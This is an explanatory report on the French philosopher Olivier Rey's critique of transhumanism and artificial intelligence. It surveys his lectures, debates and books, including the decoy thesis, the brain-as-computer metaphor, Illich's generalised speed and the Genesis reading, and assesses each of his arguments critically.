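# Olivier Rey on artificial intelligence and transhumanism: his interviews, lectures and debates

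## Who Olivier Rey is and where he has spoken about AI and transhumanism

Olivier Rey, born in Nantes in 1964, is a French philosopher of science who began as a mathematician. He is a critic of transhumanism, the view that technology can and should fundamentally improve the human condition, even to the point of replacing humans as they are now. Rey calls it a decoy (in French, *leurre*), a promise that nobody will keep but that serves a purpose as long as people believe it. He worries that people who rely on artificial intelligence may lose abilities they no longer exercise, though he also thinks a country cannot safely stay out of AI. He has made much of this case in lectures and debates, before very different audiences.

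### From mathematics to philosophy

Rey studied at the École polytechnique, a French state engineering school, and later taught there. He did research in the mathematics section of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and then moved to its philosophy section (Musumeci, 2016). In that interview, *Des chiffres et des lettres*, for the magazine *Le Regard Libre*, Rey said he had always found the division between science and letters hard to accept, and that the CNRS had let him change sections but still required him to belong to one.

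Since then he has been at the Institute for the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology (IHPST), which the CNRS runs jointly with the university Paris 1. He described it in *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2019), the published text of a lecture and the discussion after it. Abel Rey founded the institute in the early 1930s so that philosophers at the Sorbonne would keep up with the sciences, and Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher who had also completed a medical degree, later directed it. Olivier Rey told his audience that such double training is very rare. He thinks some philosophers fall for promises that a specialist would dismiss partly because most philosophers know little natural science and most scientists seldom speak in public.

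That may well be right, but it also applies to Rey. His scientific training is in mathematics, not neuroscience or medicine, so his claims about brains and bodies need support from those fields as much as a transhumanist's do.

He was still at the institute on 29 November 2024, when he gave a seminar in Rennes on ancient and modern mathematics, available as Rey (2024), *Des μαθηματα des Anciens aux mathématiques des Modernes*. He also has ties to advanced engineering. In 2023 he said he sat on the scientific council of Naval Group, which builds France's warships and submarines, and had examined candidates for entry to Polytechnique.

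MDWiki's *Olivier Rey*, an online encyclopaedia entry, lists seven books of essays and two novels. The essays mostly concern the place of science in modern society:

- *Itinéraire de l'égarement* (2003), on the part science plays in what its subtitle calls contemporary absurdity
- *Une folle solitude* (2006), on the fantasy of the self-made human being
- *Le Testament de Melville* (2011), on good and evil in Melville's *Billy Budd*
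- *Une question de taille* (2014), "A question of size", which won the Prix Bristol des Lumières
- *Quand le monde s'est fait nombre* (2016), on the rise of statistics
- *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* (2018), which won the Prix Jacques Ellul in 2019
- *Réparer l'eau* (2022), "Repairing water"

Rey draws directly on two of these books in his public statements on transhumanism. In a note to *Le serpenteau transhumaniste* ("the transhumanist baby snake", 2020), he wrote that he had taken a number of the essay's arguments from *Leurre et malheur* and *Une question de taille*. The pocket edition of the first, *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* (2020), is a short book of 204 pages. Its thesis, according to the summary, is that the promises made to the public become more extravagant as the world nears collapse. In *Le transhumanisme dévoile le leurre du Progrès* (2019), a reviewer for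 Inf'OGM, a French watchdog on genetically modified crops, found the book to be less about transhumanism than about the world that produced it. That description is fair, and readers who want a technical assessment of brain implants are unlikely to find one there.

### The word and the movement

The word "transhumanism" is much older than the movement. The historians Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti, whose work Rey relies on, traced it to Jean Coutrot, a Polytechnique-trained engineer who used it in the late 1930s. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the British biologist Julian Huxley took it up after the Second World War. Some accounts still credit Huxley with the first use, including De Lorgeril's *L'homme du futur* (2019), which says he introduced it in 1957 to replace "eugenics", a word that past abuses had made unusable. The organised movement dates from 1998,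 when the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which became Humanity+ ten years later. Bostrom went on to direct the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, co-founded Singularity University in California in 2008. The "Singularity" is his name for the moment when artificial intelligence overwhelms humankind. Rey responds to Bostrom and Kurzweil more than to any other transhumanists. The 2002 version of the movement's declaration asserts a moral right to use technology to extend one's physical, mental or reproductive capacities, for those who wish to, but Rey doubts that people would remain free to choose for long.

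Moatti attended the 2019 lecture and asked whether today's transhumanists were any different from the enthusiastic engineers of the 1930s. Rey granted that the aspirations were old. But he thought the circumstances had changed, because technology now makes the project look imminent and because the earlier versions rested on a confidence in endless progress that has since disappeared.

"Enhancement" (French *augmentation*) means using technology to raise a healthy person's capacities, as opposed to treating an illness. A "posthuman" is a being so altered by technology that it no longer counts as human. The Institut Diderot (2023), a Paris think tank, noted in its introduction to a later lecture on the subject that usage had not settled. The lecturer used "transhumanism" for enhancement and "posthumanism" for whatever might come after the boundary of humanity had been crossed. Rey uses "transhumanism"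 for both, because he takes the prefix *trans-* to suggest both that humanity is transitory and that its successors will transcend it. His target is therefore rather wide, ranging from a wristwatch that monitors its wearer's health to the uploading of minds to computers, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

### Where he has spoken

Rey's main appearances on these subjects, in order of date, are these.

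- **2015–2016, Collège des Bernardins, Paris.** This Catholic study centre devoted a year's seminar to humanism, transhumanism and posthumanism, together with the university Paris-Est Marne-la-Vallée. Rey spoke on the "superman" as something that diminished people dream of. He opened with a line from the Sex Pistols, whose singer doesn't know what he wants but knows how to get it, as a picture of a world with plenty of means and no ends. The text in circulation, *The superman, a dream of the diminished man*, is an English translation of a summary by Anne Lécu, so the wording is not Rey's.
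- **23 December 2017, France Culture.** On *Répliques*, Alain Finkielkraut's discussion programme on the public cultural radio station, Rey debated Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon turned entrepreneur and essayist who regards a certain transhumanism as inevitable. De Lorgeril reports part of the exchange, including Rey's objection to Alexandre's habit of calling the brain a computer made of meat. De Lorgeril was writing a Christian case against transhumanism for the journal *Charitas*, and he chose his extracts accordingly.
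- **19 May 2019, Forum 104, Paris.** The Université populaire du judaïsme held a study day on transhumanism "put to the test of the Bible". Rey compared the promises of transhumanism with those of the serpent in Genesis, and admitted that he knew no Hebrew and had to work from Greek, Latin and French translations. The Jewish studies journal *Pardès* printed Rey's text in March 2020.
- **2019, Institut Diderot, Paris.** This is his fullest statement on transhumanism, with questions from, among others, a physician, a physicist, a lawyer and an actuary. Several passages also occur almost word for word in the *Pardès* essay, so the two texts are really one argument given twice.
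- **19 June 2023, Maison de l'Amérique latine, Paris.** Rey met Alexandre again, at a colloquium on AI in Europe, some seven months after the release of ChatGPT had made large language models (AI systems that learn from text and answer in words) a subject for everybody. He spoke of AI as a race that nobody can leave and as a threat to human abilities. The proceedings appeared as the Patriots for Europe Foundation's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe*.

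The 2023 proceedings are a first-hand source, but their exact wording is unreliable. They record Rey as crediting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to "Andrew Wilse" and dating it to 2015. Andrew Wiles published the proof in 1995. Rey, a former CNRS mathematician, is unlikely to have got both details wrong, so careless transcription seems the better explanation.

The press adds little. *La Croix*, the Catholic daily, profiled Rey on 19 March 2011 under the title "Olivier Rey, des maths à la philo", seven years before his book on transhumanism. *Limite*, a magazine of "integral ecology", ran a piece about a day of reflection devoted to him. MDWiki gives only the titles of these two pieces, which don't show what Rey argued. It cites nothing from *Le Figaro*, the conservative daily. De Lorgeril does cite an exchange on transhumanism between the philosophers François-Xavier Bellamy and Luc Ferry,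 which that paper's opinion site ran in April 2016. The only press interview with a readable text is Musumeci's, and it deals with language, literature and mathematics, not transhumanism. This report therefore takes Rey's positions from the lecture, the essay and the 2023 debate, with the two second-hand accounts as support.

### The hosts

The magazine *Limite* called its outlook "integral ecology", which joined the defence of nature to the defence of the human being as Catholics understand it. It asked Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group of anti-industrial activists, about the phrase in an interview that the group published as *Entretien avec la revue Limite* (2017). The group answered that they were secular freethinkers and Luddites who had needed no papal encyclical to reach their conclusions, and that they were happy to meet anyone who wanted to obstruct the "machine-world", whatever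 their faith. French opposition to transhumanism is therefore not purely religious, even if religious institutions gave Rey two of his five platforms.

The 2023 colloquium had a different kind of host, the foundation then named Identité et Démocratie and now Patriots for Europe. It was the think tank of the European party to which the Rassemblement National (RN), the French nationalist party, belonged. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, an RN member of the National Assembly, moderated the debate, and Jordan Bardella, the RN's president, gave the closing speech.

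Speaking at a venue does not show agreement with its host. Alexandre told the room that the RN was the party where people thought most about AI, but Rey's printed remarks contain no such compliment. One of Rey's arguments also predated the event. In 2019 he had told the Institut Diderot audience that a people which drops out of the technological race risks subjection by those who stay in it, and gave China's humiliation by the Western powers as his example. He does seem to change his emphasis with the audience, since he discussed Genesis at the study day and military recruitment and national power at the party foundation.

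### The writers he draws on

Rey bases his arguments on the books of a particular group of twentieth-century writers. They wrote about cars, factories, bombs and schools, and none of them lived to see a large language model, so it is always worth asking whether their points apply to AI.

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), the French Protestant thinker after whom Rey's 2019 prize is named, held that technique grows according to its own possibilities and that people find purposes for it only afterwards. In Ellul's example, which appears in the Bernardins summary, people built aeroplanes because they had engines too powerful for a car, not because they wanted to fly like Icarus. Rey also cites him for the idea that after science drove the sacred out of nature, science and technology themselves became sacred.

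From Ivan Illich (1926–2002), an Austrian-born priest and social critic, Rey takes the claim that tools past a certain size begin to defeat their purpose. The standard illustration is "generalised speed", which divides the distance a driver covers not by the time on the road alone but by that time plus the hours of work that pay for the car:

generalised speed = distance ÷ (travel time + working time spent to buy and run the car)

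The second term hardly matters for a very rich driver, but Rey says that for a poor one the result is close to the speed of a bicycle.

Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German philosopher, coined the term "Promethean shame" for the inferiority people feel before machines they have made. He also thought that since 1945 humanity had been living in a reprieve rather than in an era that would give way to others. Rey uses the first idea to explain why anyone would want a technological upgrade, and the second to explain the gloom in which transhumanism now attracts an audience.

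Rey cites Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), the German-born political theorist, twice in the 2019 discussion. He borrows her idea that births constantly renew the world, which counts against a society of people who go on living and have few children. When a lawyer in the audience asked whether transhumanism was a religion, he answered with her remark that using a shoe heel to drive in a nail does not make it a hammer. He thinks transhumanism contains religious material but is not a religion.

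The French philosopher Simone Weil (1909–1943) matters most for what Rey says about AI. She held that the real purpose of education is to develop attention, and that the subject a pupil studies matters less than the effort of attending to it. In the 2023 debate, Rey based his case for keeping children away from digital tools partly on her ideas. He had quoted her more lightheartedly to Musumeci seven years earlier. Her brother André, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, had compared mathematics to sculpture in a very hard stone, and she replied that anyone with a vocation for sculpture should become a sculptor.

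## Why Rey calls transhumanism a decoy

Rey doesn't think that all enhancement technology is fake. When he talks of a decoy, Rey told his 2019 audience, he means that the dazzling enhancements exist mainly to get reluctant people to consent to ever more technology and monitoring in their lives. The argument has five steps:

1. The spectacular promises, such as immortality or uploading a mind to a computer, will fail, because they treat a living being as a computer.
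2. Corporate money doesn't show otherwise, since a project can be good for business without ever succeeding.
3. The promises serve to win over people who have lost faith in progress.
4. The modest enhancements that are feasible cost more freedom than they give.
5. People may have to adopt them all the same, as they had to adopt the mobile phone.

Some of these claims don't depend on the others. Someone could believe in mind uploading and still not want a wristwatch that sends data to Google. But Rey's explanation of the big promises does depend on his claim that the realistic, modest enhancements aren't attractive enough, since otherwise nobody would need to promise people immortality.

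### Brains, computers and living things

People called the first electronic calculators "electronic brains" because they did jobs that only brains had done before. Rey thinks the metaphor has since been reversed, and that transhumanists now see the brain as a computer, a "meat machine". (People usually attribute the phrase to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, but he credited his colleague Edward Fredkin.) If the brain is a computer, one can upgrade it with extra components or copy its contents to another machine. Rey replies that this confuses a metaphor with reality. He says that mind uploading makes no sense to a real brain specialist, and that thinking involves the whole body. Hormones, for instance, play an essential part in decisions.

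The philosopher and psychoanalyst Miguel Benasayag makes much the same case in the interview *Nous ne sommes pas des machines* (2017). He says that experience constantly reshapes the brain's networks, and that one can't isolate the brain from the body or the body from the rest of the living world.

This is a fair objection to the idea that a scan of the brain alone would yield the person. It is weaker against a simulation that included the body and its hormones, which may be hopelessly difficult but isn't a meaningless idea. Many philosophers of mind hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. Rey doesn't respond to that view here, nor does he name a brain specialist. The physicist Pierre Papon, who was in the audience, gave him better support by saying that most of the experts on neuroscience and AI whom Papon reads admit they don't understand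 what consciousness is. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a date for mind uploading, though it doesn't prove that nobody will ever do it.

Rey has a more general reason for distrusting the computer picture. *Le vivant, tourment de la science moderne* (Rey, 2019), a short article for the Quebec magazine *Relations*, starts from the word "physics", which comes from a Greek verb for being born and growing. Aristotle's *Physics* deals with living things first and lifeless matter afterwards. Scientists since Galileo have reversed that order, because they looked for the mathematics in nature, found it most easily in lifeless matter, and then had trouble with life. Rey asks the reader to imagine the intelligence that the mathematician Laplace described in 1814, which knows every force and position in the universe and can calculate the whole past and future. Rey says it would see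 clouds of particles clumping together and dispersing, but no living beings.

It would miss purpose. From a bridge on a sunny day, a person can pick out a fish among the glints on the water, especially if it is swimming against the current. Rey thinks we immediately recognize the fish as alive because we have aims ourselves. The biochemist Jacques Monod saw a contradiction here, since scientists refuse to explain things by purposes, yet living things have them. Rey turns this into a dilemma. Either modern science can fully grasp life, in which case purpose disappears and what it has grasped is no longer life, or it can't, and must give up its claim to be universal. In his view, biologists cope with this by reducing every purpose to self-preservation.

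In his 2018 book, Rey applies this argument to the biologist Richard Dawkins, according to *Engaño y daño del transhumanismo* (Barahona Plaza, 2021), a favourable review of the Spanish edition. Rey argues that Dawkins makes the organism a blind servant of its genes, but has to call the genes selfish to do this, which brings purpose back into the explanation.

The fish is a nice example, but a robot fish swimming upstream would stand out in the same way. A biologist can explain how natural selection produced creatures with aims without denying that those creatures have aims. An intelligence that saw only particles wouldn't see rivers or computers either, so Laplace's thought experiment doesn't show anything special about life.

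Rey has proved wrong on one point, the linking of brains to machines. In his essay on Genesis, he listed human–machine symbiosis with immortality among transhumanism's unserious promises, and blamed the computer metaphor for the idea that a brain can be connected directly to a machine. But in 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported making such a connection for a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Electrodes in his brain let a computer speak the words he was trying to say, with about 97% accuracy. A computer can read useful signals from the brain even if the brain isn't a computer. However, the implant treated a loss of speech caused by illness and didn't improve a healthy brain, so it doesn't refute Rey's doubts about upgrades.

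### Google's money

Rey says large companies might put money into something impossible. Investors make mistakes, and a company may also back a project because it helps business now, whether or not it ever works. He is not impressed by eminent supporters either. There are so many scientists, Rey writes, that some are bound to say senseless things, especially outside their own field and when doing so brings fame or money.

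Rey's example is Verily, Google's health subsidiary. In 2017 Verily announced that it would follow 10,000 people for at least four years, sequencing their genomes, having them wear a sensor-filled "Study Watch" at all times, running many other tests, and collecting information about how they lived. The declared aims were to draw up a "map of human health", understand how people pass from health to illness, and find early signs of disease. Google had meanwhile formed alliances with drug companies including Pfizer, Novartis and Sanofi. In Rey's account, Google finds correlations in the data, the drug companies sell each person a product supposedly suited to them, and everyone ends up constantly worrying about their health. He sees this as the opposite of health, because he thinks being healthy means not thinking about one's health.

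Rey is right that funding doesn't prove feasibility. But Verily is an odd example, because the aims he quotes are those of an ordinary long-term medical study, not transhumanist ones. The case shows that Google has a commercial interest in health data, which few people would deny, but not that talk of immortality helps Google collect it. It would help to know whether people who had heard such talk were more willing to wear the watch. Rey's definition of health is also doubtful. A man with undetected high blood pressure doesn't think about his health at all, but he would be better off if somebody measured his blood pressure.

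### A replacement for progress

Rey draws on the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's *La Condition postmoderne* (1979) to explain why the promises have grown so large. Lyotard thought two big stories had once justified science. In one, knowledge would free people from superstition and their old masters. In the other, which inspired the German universities of the 19th century, knowledge fulfilled the life of the mind. Both lost credibility in the 20th century and were replaced by the standard of efficiency, by which a technical move is good if it does more or uses fewer resources.

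Rey says people used to believe in progress and now get mere innovation, without knowing whether it makes anything better. More and more of them wonder whether it is worth wearing themselves out to keep up. This doubt is bad for consumption and growth, so the promises have to get bigger to make up for the lost faith. The old stories of progress were about humanity, whereas transhumanists offer to enhance people one by one, and Rey complains that they don't care what a society of enhanced people would be like.

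Inf'OGM reports that the book compares this with the selling of genetically modified crops. The public hears that the technique opens a new era and will solve world hunger, that people have been modifying plants since the Neolithic, and that nobody can stop progress anyway. It is hard to see how the technique can both open a new era and be what farmers have always done, and a salesman who says both is probably choosing whatever persuades the listener.

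Still, there is less evidence for this step than for any of the others. Rey cites no survey showing that hearing about immortality made people who had lost faith in progress more compliant. Hearing about it might well make them more suspicious, as it did Rey. He leaves open whether transhumanists are cynics or simpletons, and he doesn't strictly need to decide, since a false promise can be useful to a company even if the person making it is sincere. But he then has to show that the promise is useful, which the Verily case doesn't do.

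The biologist Jacques Testart defended a more cautious version of the claim against Laurent Alexandre. According to Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), he said that most transhumanist promises are vain but will still affect society, a view one can accept without knowing what anybody intended.

Rey is angriest about transhumanism's effect as a distraction. In 2019 he called it obscene to talk of pushing back death just when life expectancy in the United States had begun to fall. It had fallen from 78.9 years in 2014 to 78.6 in 2017. The Covid-19 pandemic then brought it down to 76.4 in 2021, but by 2024 it had reached 79.0, the highest on record. So his contrast was fair at the time but has since lost its force, although Americans still die several years younger than the French.

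### Does enhancement work at all?

Luc Perrinot, a physician who attended the 2019 lecture, was surprised that critics of transhumanism neglected what he thought was their best argument. He said that for at least a century, advances in medical technology had aimed to make up for deficiencies and handicaps, and that every attempt to enhance healthy people had failed completely. Rey answered that this was exactly what he meant by a decoy. He added that every intervention on the body carries risks, which are easier to accept the more serious the illness, and hard to justify for a doubtful enhancement.

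"Completely" is too strong. Vaccines go mostly to healthy people and raise their resistance to disease. Doping also works, which is why sports bodies test for it, and Rey had used it as an example in the lecture. Rey can't consistently agree that every enhancement has failed and warn that some will give their users an edge. Perrinot is closer to right if enhancement means improving a healthy body without harming it in some other way.

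### Offers that become obligations

In the lecture, Rey gives the example of doping, which he says shortens lives but improves results in the short run. For a poor athlete, good results may be the only way to a decent living, which lengthens life. So the athlete may have to take something harmful in order to live longer. To use invented figures, if poverty would shorten an athlete's life by ten years and doping would shorten it by four, an athlete who escapes poverty by doping gains six years. But if all his rivals dope too, roughly the same people win as before, and everyone loses four years of life.

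Rey expects implants to spread in a similar way. He calls the credit card and the mobile phone prostheses that one can still take off, and points out how quickly they became indispensable. What begins as an extra possibility turns into an obligation, because anyone who refuses it drops out of ordinary social life. (He makes the same point about whole countries that fall behind in technology.)

Enhancement would make people dependent. French households already complain about the share of their budget that they can't avoid spending, Rey writes, and enhanced people would also have to pay for upkeep and constant updates. They couldn't revolt like the Gilets jaunes, the protesters who occupied French roundabouts from late 2018, because the people in charge could switch off their implants remotely, and the users would have forgotten how to live without them.

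The switching-off is speculation, but the worry about upkeep has a precedent. Around 2020 the American company Second Sight, which was short of money, stopped supporting the retinal implants it had sold to blind people. Patients whose devices later failed had nobody to repair them. Blind people had good reason to accept that risk, but a healthy person would be accepting the same dependence for much less benefit.

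Modest enhancements may not always take away more freedom than they give. Rey grants that some of the benefits are real, but he weighs them on everyone's behalf. His own example is the mobile phone, which is hard to live without, though many owners would say that it has given them more freedom than it took. CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme* shares his view that the movement is an imposture, but it doesn't reject brain implants, gene therapy or bionic prostheses outright. It calls only for vigilance about the role they come to play in the system as a whole.

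Rey has little hope that politics will solve this problem. In a passage that Barahona Plaza quotes, he writes that it is a "sinister joke" to call for unlimited technological development and trust democracy to prevent the abuses. But in sport, rules do some good. The authorities ban doping, test for it and take back medals. Some athletes still dope, but a clean athlete can have a career. This doesn't refute Rey, because a ban is a limit and he is attacking people who want none, but it does show that an enhancement needn't become compulsory just because it gives an advantage.

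### Who could afford it

Another member of the audience, Jean-Pierre Gualezzi, worried that only people with money would get enhancement. Rey replied that Technoprog, an association of French transhumanists, campaigns for everybody's right to enhancement, and that this was either silliness or a cynical talking point. He said that past a certain threshold, technology drives people further apart even when everybody has it. He illustrated this with Illich's generalised speed, which counts the hours worked to pay for a car as part of the travel time. Jean-Pierre Dupuy did the original calculations for an appendix to Illich's book *Énergie et équité*.

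In an invented example, two people each drive 10,000 km a year at an average of 40 km/h, which takes 250 hours. The car costs each of them 5,000 euros a year. One earns 100 euros an hour and works 50 hours to pay for it, so the generalised speed is 10,000 ÷ 300, or 33 km/h. The other earns 10 euros an hour and works 500 hours, which gives 10,000 ÷ 750, or 13 km/h. The table also shows the results for a car twice as fast, first at the same cost and then at a tenth of it.

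| Average speed and yearly cost | Earning 100 euros an hour | Earning 10 euros an hour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, 5,000 euros | 33 km/h | 13 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 80 km/h, 5,000 euros | 57 km/h | 16 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 80 km/h, 500 euros | 77 km/h | 57 km/h | 20 km/h |

At the same cost, doubling the car's speed doubles the gap. The low earner can never exceed 20 km/h at that price, even if the car arrived instantly, because the 500 hours of work would remain. The arithmetic supports Rey's point.

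But the low earner gains a little, from 13 to 16 km/h. The argument that faster cars make poor people worse off also depends on Illich's claim, which Rey used at the Bernardins, that cars increase the distances people have to cover until walking is no longer possible.

The bottom row fits Rey's argument less well. When the car is cheap, the gap goes back to what it was, and the low earner travels at nearly three-quarters of the high earner's speed instead of two-fifths. So whether enhancement would increase inequality depends a great deal on what it costs and who pays, which is what Technoprog's demand is about. Rey said it was dishonest or blind to claim that enhancement wouldn't widen inequality, but he gave no reason to think that implants would stay expensive or that public insurance couldn't cover them. He would do better to press the objection that even a free implant would leave its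 owner dependent on whoever maintains it.

### People who already feel diminished

Rey thinks people find such a poor bargain tempting because modern life has already diminished them. In an early version of this argument, published in an Italian journal, Rey (2014, *Il superuomo*) argued that companies struggle to sell more devices to people who already own too many, and that the human body is the only market left. To sell to it, companies must first convince people that their bodies are deficient. This is easy because people already feel Anders's "Promethean shame". Rey thinks they feel it most in hospitals, where the body looks so fragile and archaic next to the equipment around it.

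People have also lost practical abilities. La Vie des idées (2016), reviewing *Une question de taille*, highlighted Rey's remark that people are helpless without their "access provider", and that this dependence makes them dream of the enhanced human. The more dependent people are, the more they fantasise about power, and they look for it in the technology that made them dependent. In a passage of the 2018 book that Barahona Plaza quotes with approval, Rey adds that business is happy to take people's bodies from them and sell those bodies back in detachable parts.

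In 2014 Rey reassured people that a machine beats humans only in the narrow area where it excels. A chess computer can only play chess, he said, and nobody boasted any longer of building a computer that could pass Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. But a single large language model can now hold a conversation, write software and do advanced mathematics, and such models have passed versions of Turing's test. If people feel ashamed in front of machines, they have more cause to now than when Rey wrote, and he can no longer tell them that the comparison is unfair because the machine does only one thing.

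This shame may not lead people to want enhancement. If Rey is right, those who depend most on technology should want it most. Yet when the lawyer Bouziane Behillil told him in 2019 that young people were resisting the whole model, Rey replied that they were divided, demonstrating against climate change while using their smartphones constantly. He didn't say that they longed for implants. His description sounds true of many people, but it isn't what one would expect from his theory.

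The journal that published the 2014 essay printed a reply in the same issue, "Who's afraid of technology?", by the philosopher of science Paolo Musso, and its editors told readers that Musso's position was quite different from Rey's. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois posed a more general challenge by arguing that transhumanism should be studied for itself and not as a symptom of something else. In *Humain, transhumain*, a review of Hottois's book on the subject, Deprez (2018) asks why humans shouldn't count as cyborgs by nature. If people have always lived through their tools, technology can't have diminished a person who was once complete without it.

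Rey found Hottois's development astonishing because Ellul had written the preface to one of Hottois's earlier books. That doesn't answer Hottois, but Rey can answer him with Illich's threshold, past which, Rey writes, technical progress began to undo the independence it had given people. On this view, a bicycle and a brain implant are both tools, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Rey doesn't say how to find the threshold for a technology that hardly anybody has used yet.

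## Human limits, the planet's limits and the charge of hubris

Rey also accuses transhumanists of hubris, the refusal to accept any limit at all. This objection doesn't depend on finding Illich's threshold. According to La Vie des idées, *Une question de taille* treats excess and the loss of limits as the most acute problem of our time, and one that earlier critics such as Anders had not properly linked to scale. The charge of hubris has two independent parts, one about death and desire and the other about energy and a damaged planet.

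### Going beyond limits and abolishing them

In the 2019 discussion, Rey distinguished going beyond particular limits, as a vaccine or an aeroplane lets people do, from doing away with limit as such. Hubris is the hope that one day nothing will stand between people and what they want. Rey himself raised the objection that perhaps our ancestors accepted limits only because they had no choice, and technology lets us drop the habit. He answered that no device will ever abolish limit as such, so people who have learned to expect otherwise will find any limit they run into unbearable.

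His example is Tolstoy's novella *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* (1886), about a successful judge who falls fatally ill and can't believe that he himself will die. Rey takes it to show that modern man faces death more helplessly than any of his predecessors. The story partly supports him, since the judge's one real comfort is a peasant servant who treats dying as ordinary. But Ilyich is unprepared because he has led a comfortable life in which nobody mentions dying, and nobody has promised him a technological escape from death. A person who had counted on immortality might plausibly take a fatal diagnosis harder, but Rey cites no comparison of people with and without such hopes.

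It is also unclear how many transhumanists want to abolish limit as such. Deprez explains that the aim Gilbert Hottois defends is "amortality", which means not dying of disease or old age while remaining liable to die in an accident. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, estimates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. The sum is simple. If the risk of dying is about one in a thousand each year, then

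average lifespan ≈ 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 years

Everybody would still die, so by Rey's own distinction that is going beyond a limit, though a colossal one. David Pearce is easier to criticize, since Rey quotes him as announcing an era in which gradients of pleasure replace every unpleasant experience.

If humans are cyborgs by nature, as Hottois believes, they have no natural limit to cross. He argues that because the species has no fixed nature, people are free to modify themselves, and the line between repair and improvement blurs. He concludes that improvement is an individual right and a collective duty, because we are ethically obliged to fight suffering and death. This argument is effective against anyone who rejects enhancement merely as unnatural, but less so against Rey, because a creature with no fixed nature still can't have everything it wants. Even if people have always changed themselves,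 that doesn't show which changes are good.

Ariel Kyrou, the essayist and journalist whose question had prompted Rey's distinction, worried less about the doctrine than about the way its imagery was taking over society. He thought that concentrating on a few thinkers such as Bostrom made this harder to see. Rey largely agreed. He said that people depend on the technical system for almost everything, so they absorb its demands and even their daydreams become technological. But he thought the change was shallow. Star Wars succeeded around the world, he argued, because its science fiction rests on age-old questions, and a child can still make sense of the epic of Gilgamesh. He therefore saw no need to invent a rival imagery and thought people only had to remember the old stories.

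Gilgamesh is an awkward choice because its hero looks for a way to escape death. He fails, which is Rey's point, but the wish is evidently about as old as literature. If Kyrou is right, refuting Bostrom won't achieve much, since most people who absorb the imagery have never read him.

### Prometheus and the serpent

Rey would like people to remember old stories such as that of Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for humankind. Only *Prometheus Bound* survives from Aeschylus's trilogy about him, and it ends with the hero chained to his rock and cursing the gods. Rey pointed out that, according to allusions in other texts, Heracles later freed Prometheus, who made peace with Zeus and taught him what he must refrain from doing to keep his throne. So if modernity is Promethean, as people often say, it ought to follow its transgression by reconciling with the gods who guard limits.

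This is a good correction to the popular image of Prometheus. But in the usual reconstruction of the lost ending, Zeus has to give up the sea nymph Thetis, whose son is destined to be stronger than his father. Zeus accepts a limit that Prometheus teaches him, and humans keep the fire. A defender of technology who wanted some restraint could use this ending as well as Rey can.

Rey gives a fuller reading of Genesis in *Le serpenteau transhumaniste*. God makes humans in his image, which Rey takes as a call to resemble him, and the story then offers two ways of doing so. God forbids the fruit of one tree. Rey calls this an extra gift, although it looks like a restriction, because there is plenty of other fruit and humans learn that their power includes the power *not* to do something. God's power always goes together with wisdom and love, whereas humans can do things that are unwise or unloving,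 so they come to resemble God by holding back. The serpent tells them instead that God is a jealous ruler who imposed the ban to keep them down. They eat, and their knowledge gets worse. Rey finds it significant that God pronounces the ban just before creating Eve, because people must restrain their wish for control to know somebody else properly.

In Rey's view, transhumanists repeat the serpent's offer, and the people who accept it will end up as "monitored animals", not gods. He acknowledges that he is following one thread of Greek and Latin commentary among countless others. His reading is somewhat hard to reconcile with Genesis, where God later says that man "has become like one of us", so Rey has to take this to mean that humans have become God's rivals.

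People can think that holding back is sometimes a strength without believing in Genesis. A surgeon who could operate but decides not to is exercising skill. But in Genesis God says which tree is forbidden, and nobody has said in the same way what is forbidden in gene therapy or brain implants.

Biblical comparisons are still in use. In *L’humanité, encore et toujours !*, a piece for the French magazine *Causeur*, Nofri (2026) describes Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica humanitas* as contrasting the common good with Silicon Valley's proud Tower of Babel. Babel arguably fits the AI companies better than Eden does, because Babel was a huge collective building project. The pope also reminds readers that the machine is a means and not an end, which is a warning about how people use it rather than a ban.

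### Whose limits?

The magazine *Limite*, which Lesch (2025) dates from 2015 to 2022, shows how many other commitments an appeal to limits can involve. In his article *Limite*, Flipo (2019) judged the magazine conservative but not far-right, and found Muslim and left-wing contributors as well as Catholic conservatives. He began with *Nos limites* (2014), which many regard as the magazine's founding book. Its writers wanted to preserve the borders between men and women, between humans and animals, and between what people may and may not sell. Someone who doubts the wisdom of brain implants might not want to preserve all these borders.

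Miguel Benasayag, who shares Rey's view that the brain is not a computer, has criticised this kind of appeal to limits. *Nos limites ne sont pas les leurs* (Benasayag and Coutellec, 2018) distinguishes the limit as threshold, as bound and as frontier, and argues for keeping all three in tension. Benasayag and Coutellec warn that when the idea of a bound dominates, calls to respect limits become calls to order. Rey seems to use "limit" in different senses at different times. Illich's threshold depends on effects that one could in principle measure, while the forbidden fruit is a bound that an authority sets. Evidence that cars have passed a threshold doesn't show that anyone has the authority to forbid an implant.

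One argument in *Limite* itself doesn't depend on such an authority. Pièces et main d'œuvre told the magazine that creating an "enhanced" human also creates a "diminished" one, who can't or won't merge with machines, so class struggle becomes a struggle between species. That may be exaggerated, but it concerns what enhancement would do to other people, not whether it offends a sacred order. Ecologists don't seem to need the charge of hubris either. Chamel studied an informal network of them and found that they made little use of the idea.

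### Ancient and modern Gnostics

Rey compares transhumanists to the Gnostics, Christian heretics of the second and third centuries who thought that an evil power had made the material world. They sought salvation by freeing the spirit from the flesh through a special knowledge, *gnosis*. Rey acknowledges that the ancient Gnostics wanted to escape from matter, while transhumanists want to use technology to subject it to the mind. He takes the general idea from Eric Voegelin, a German-born political philosopher who wrote in 1952 that the essence of modernity was the growth of Gnosticism. Rey wasn't the first to apply it to transhumanism, since Deprez finds it in a 2009 book by the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier.

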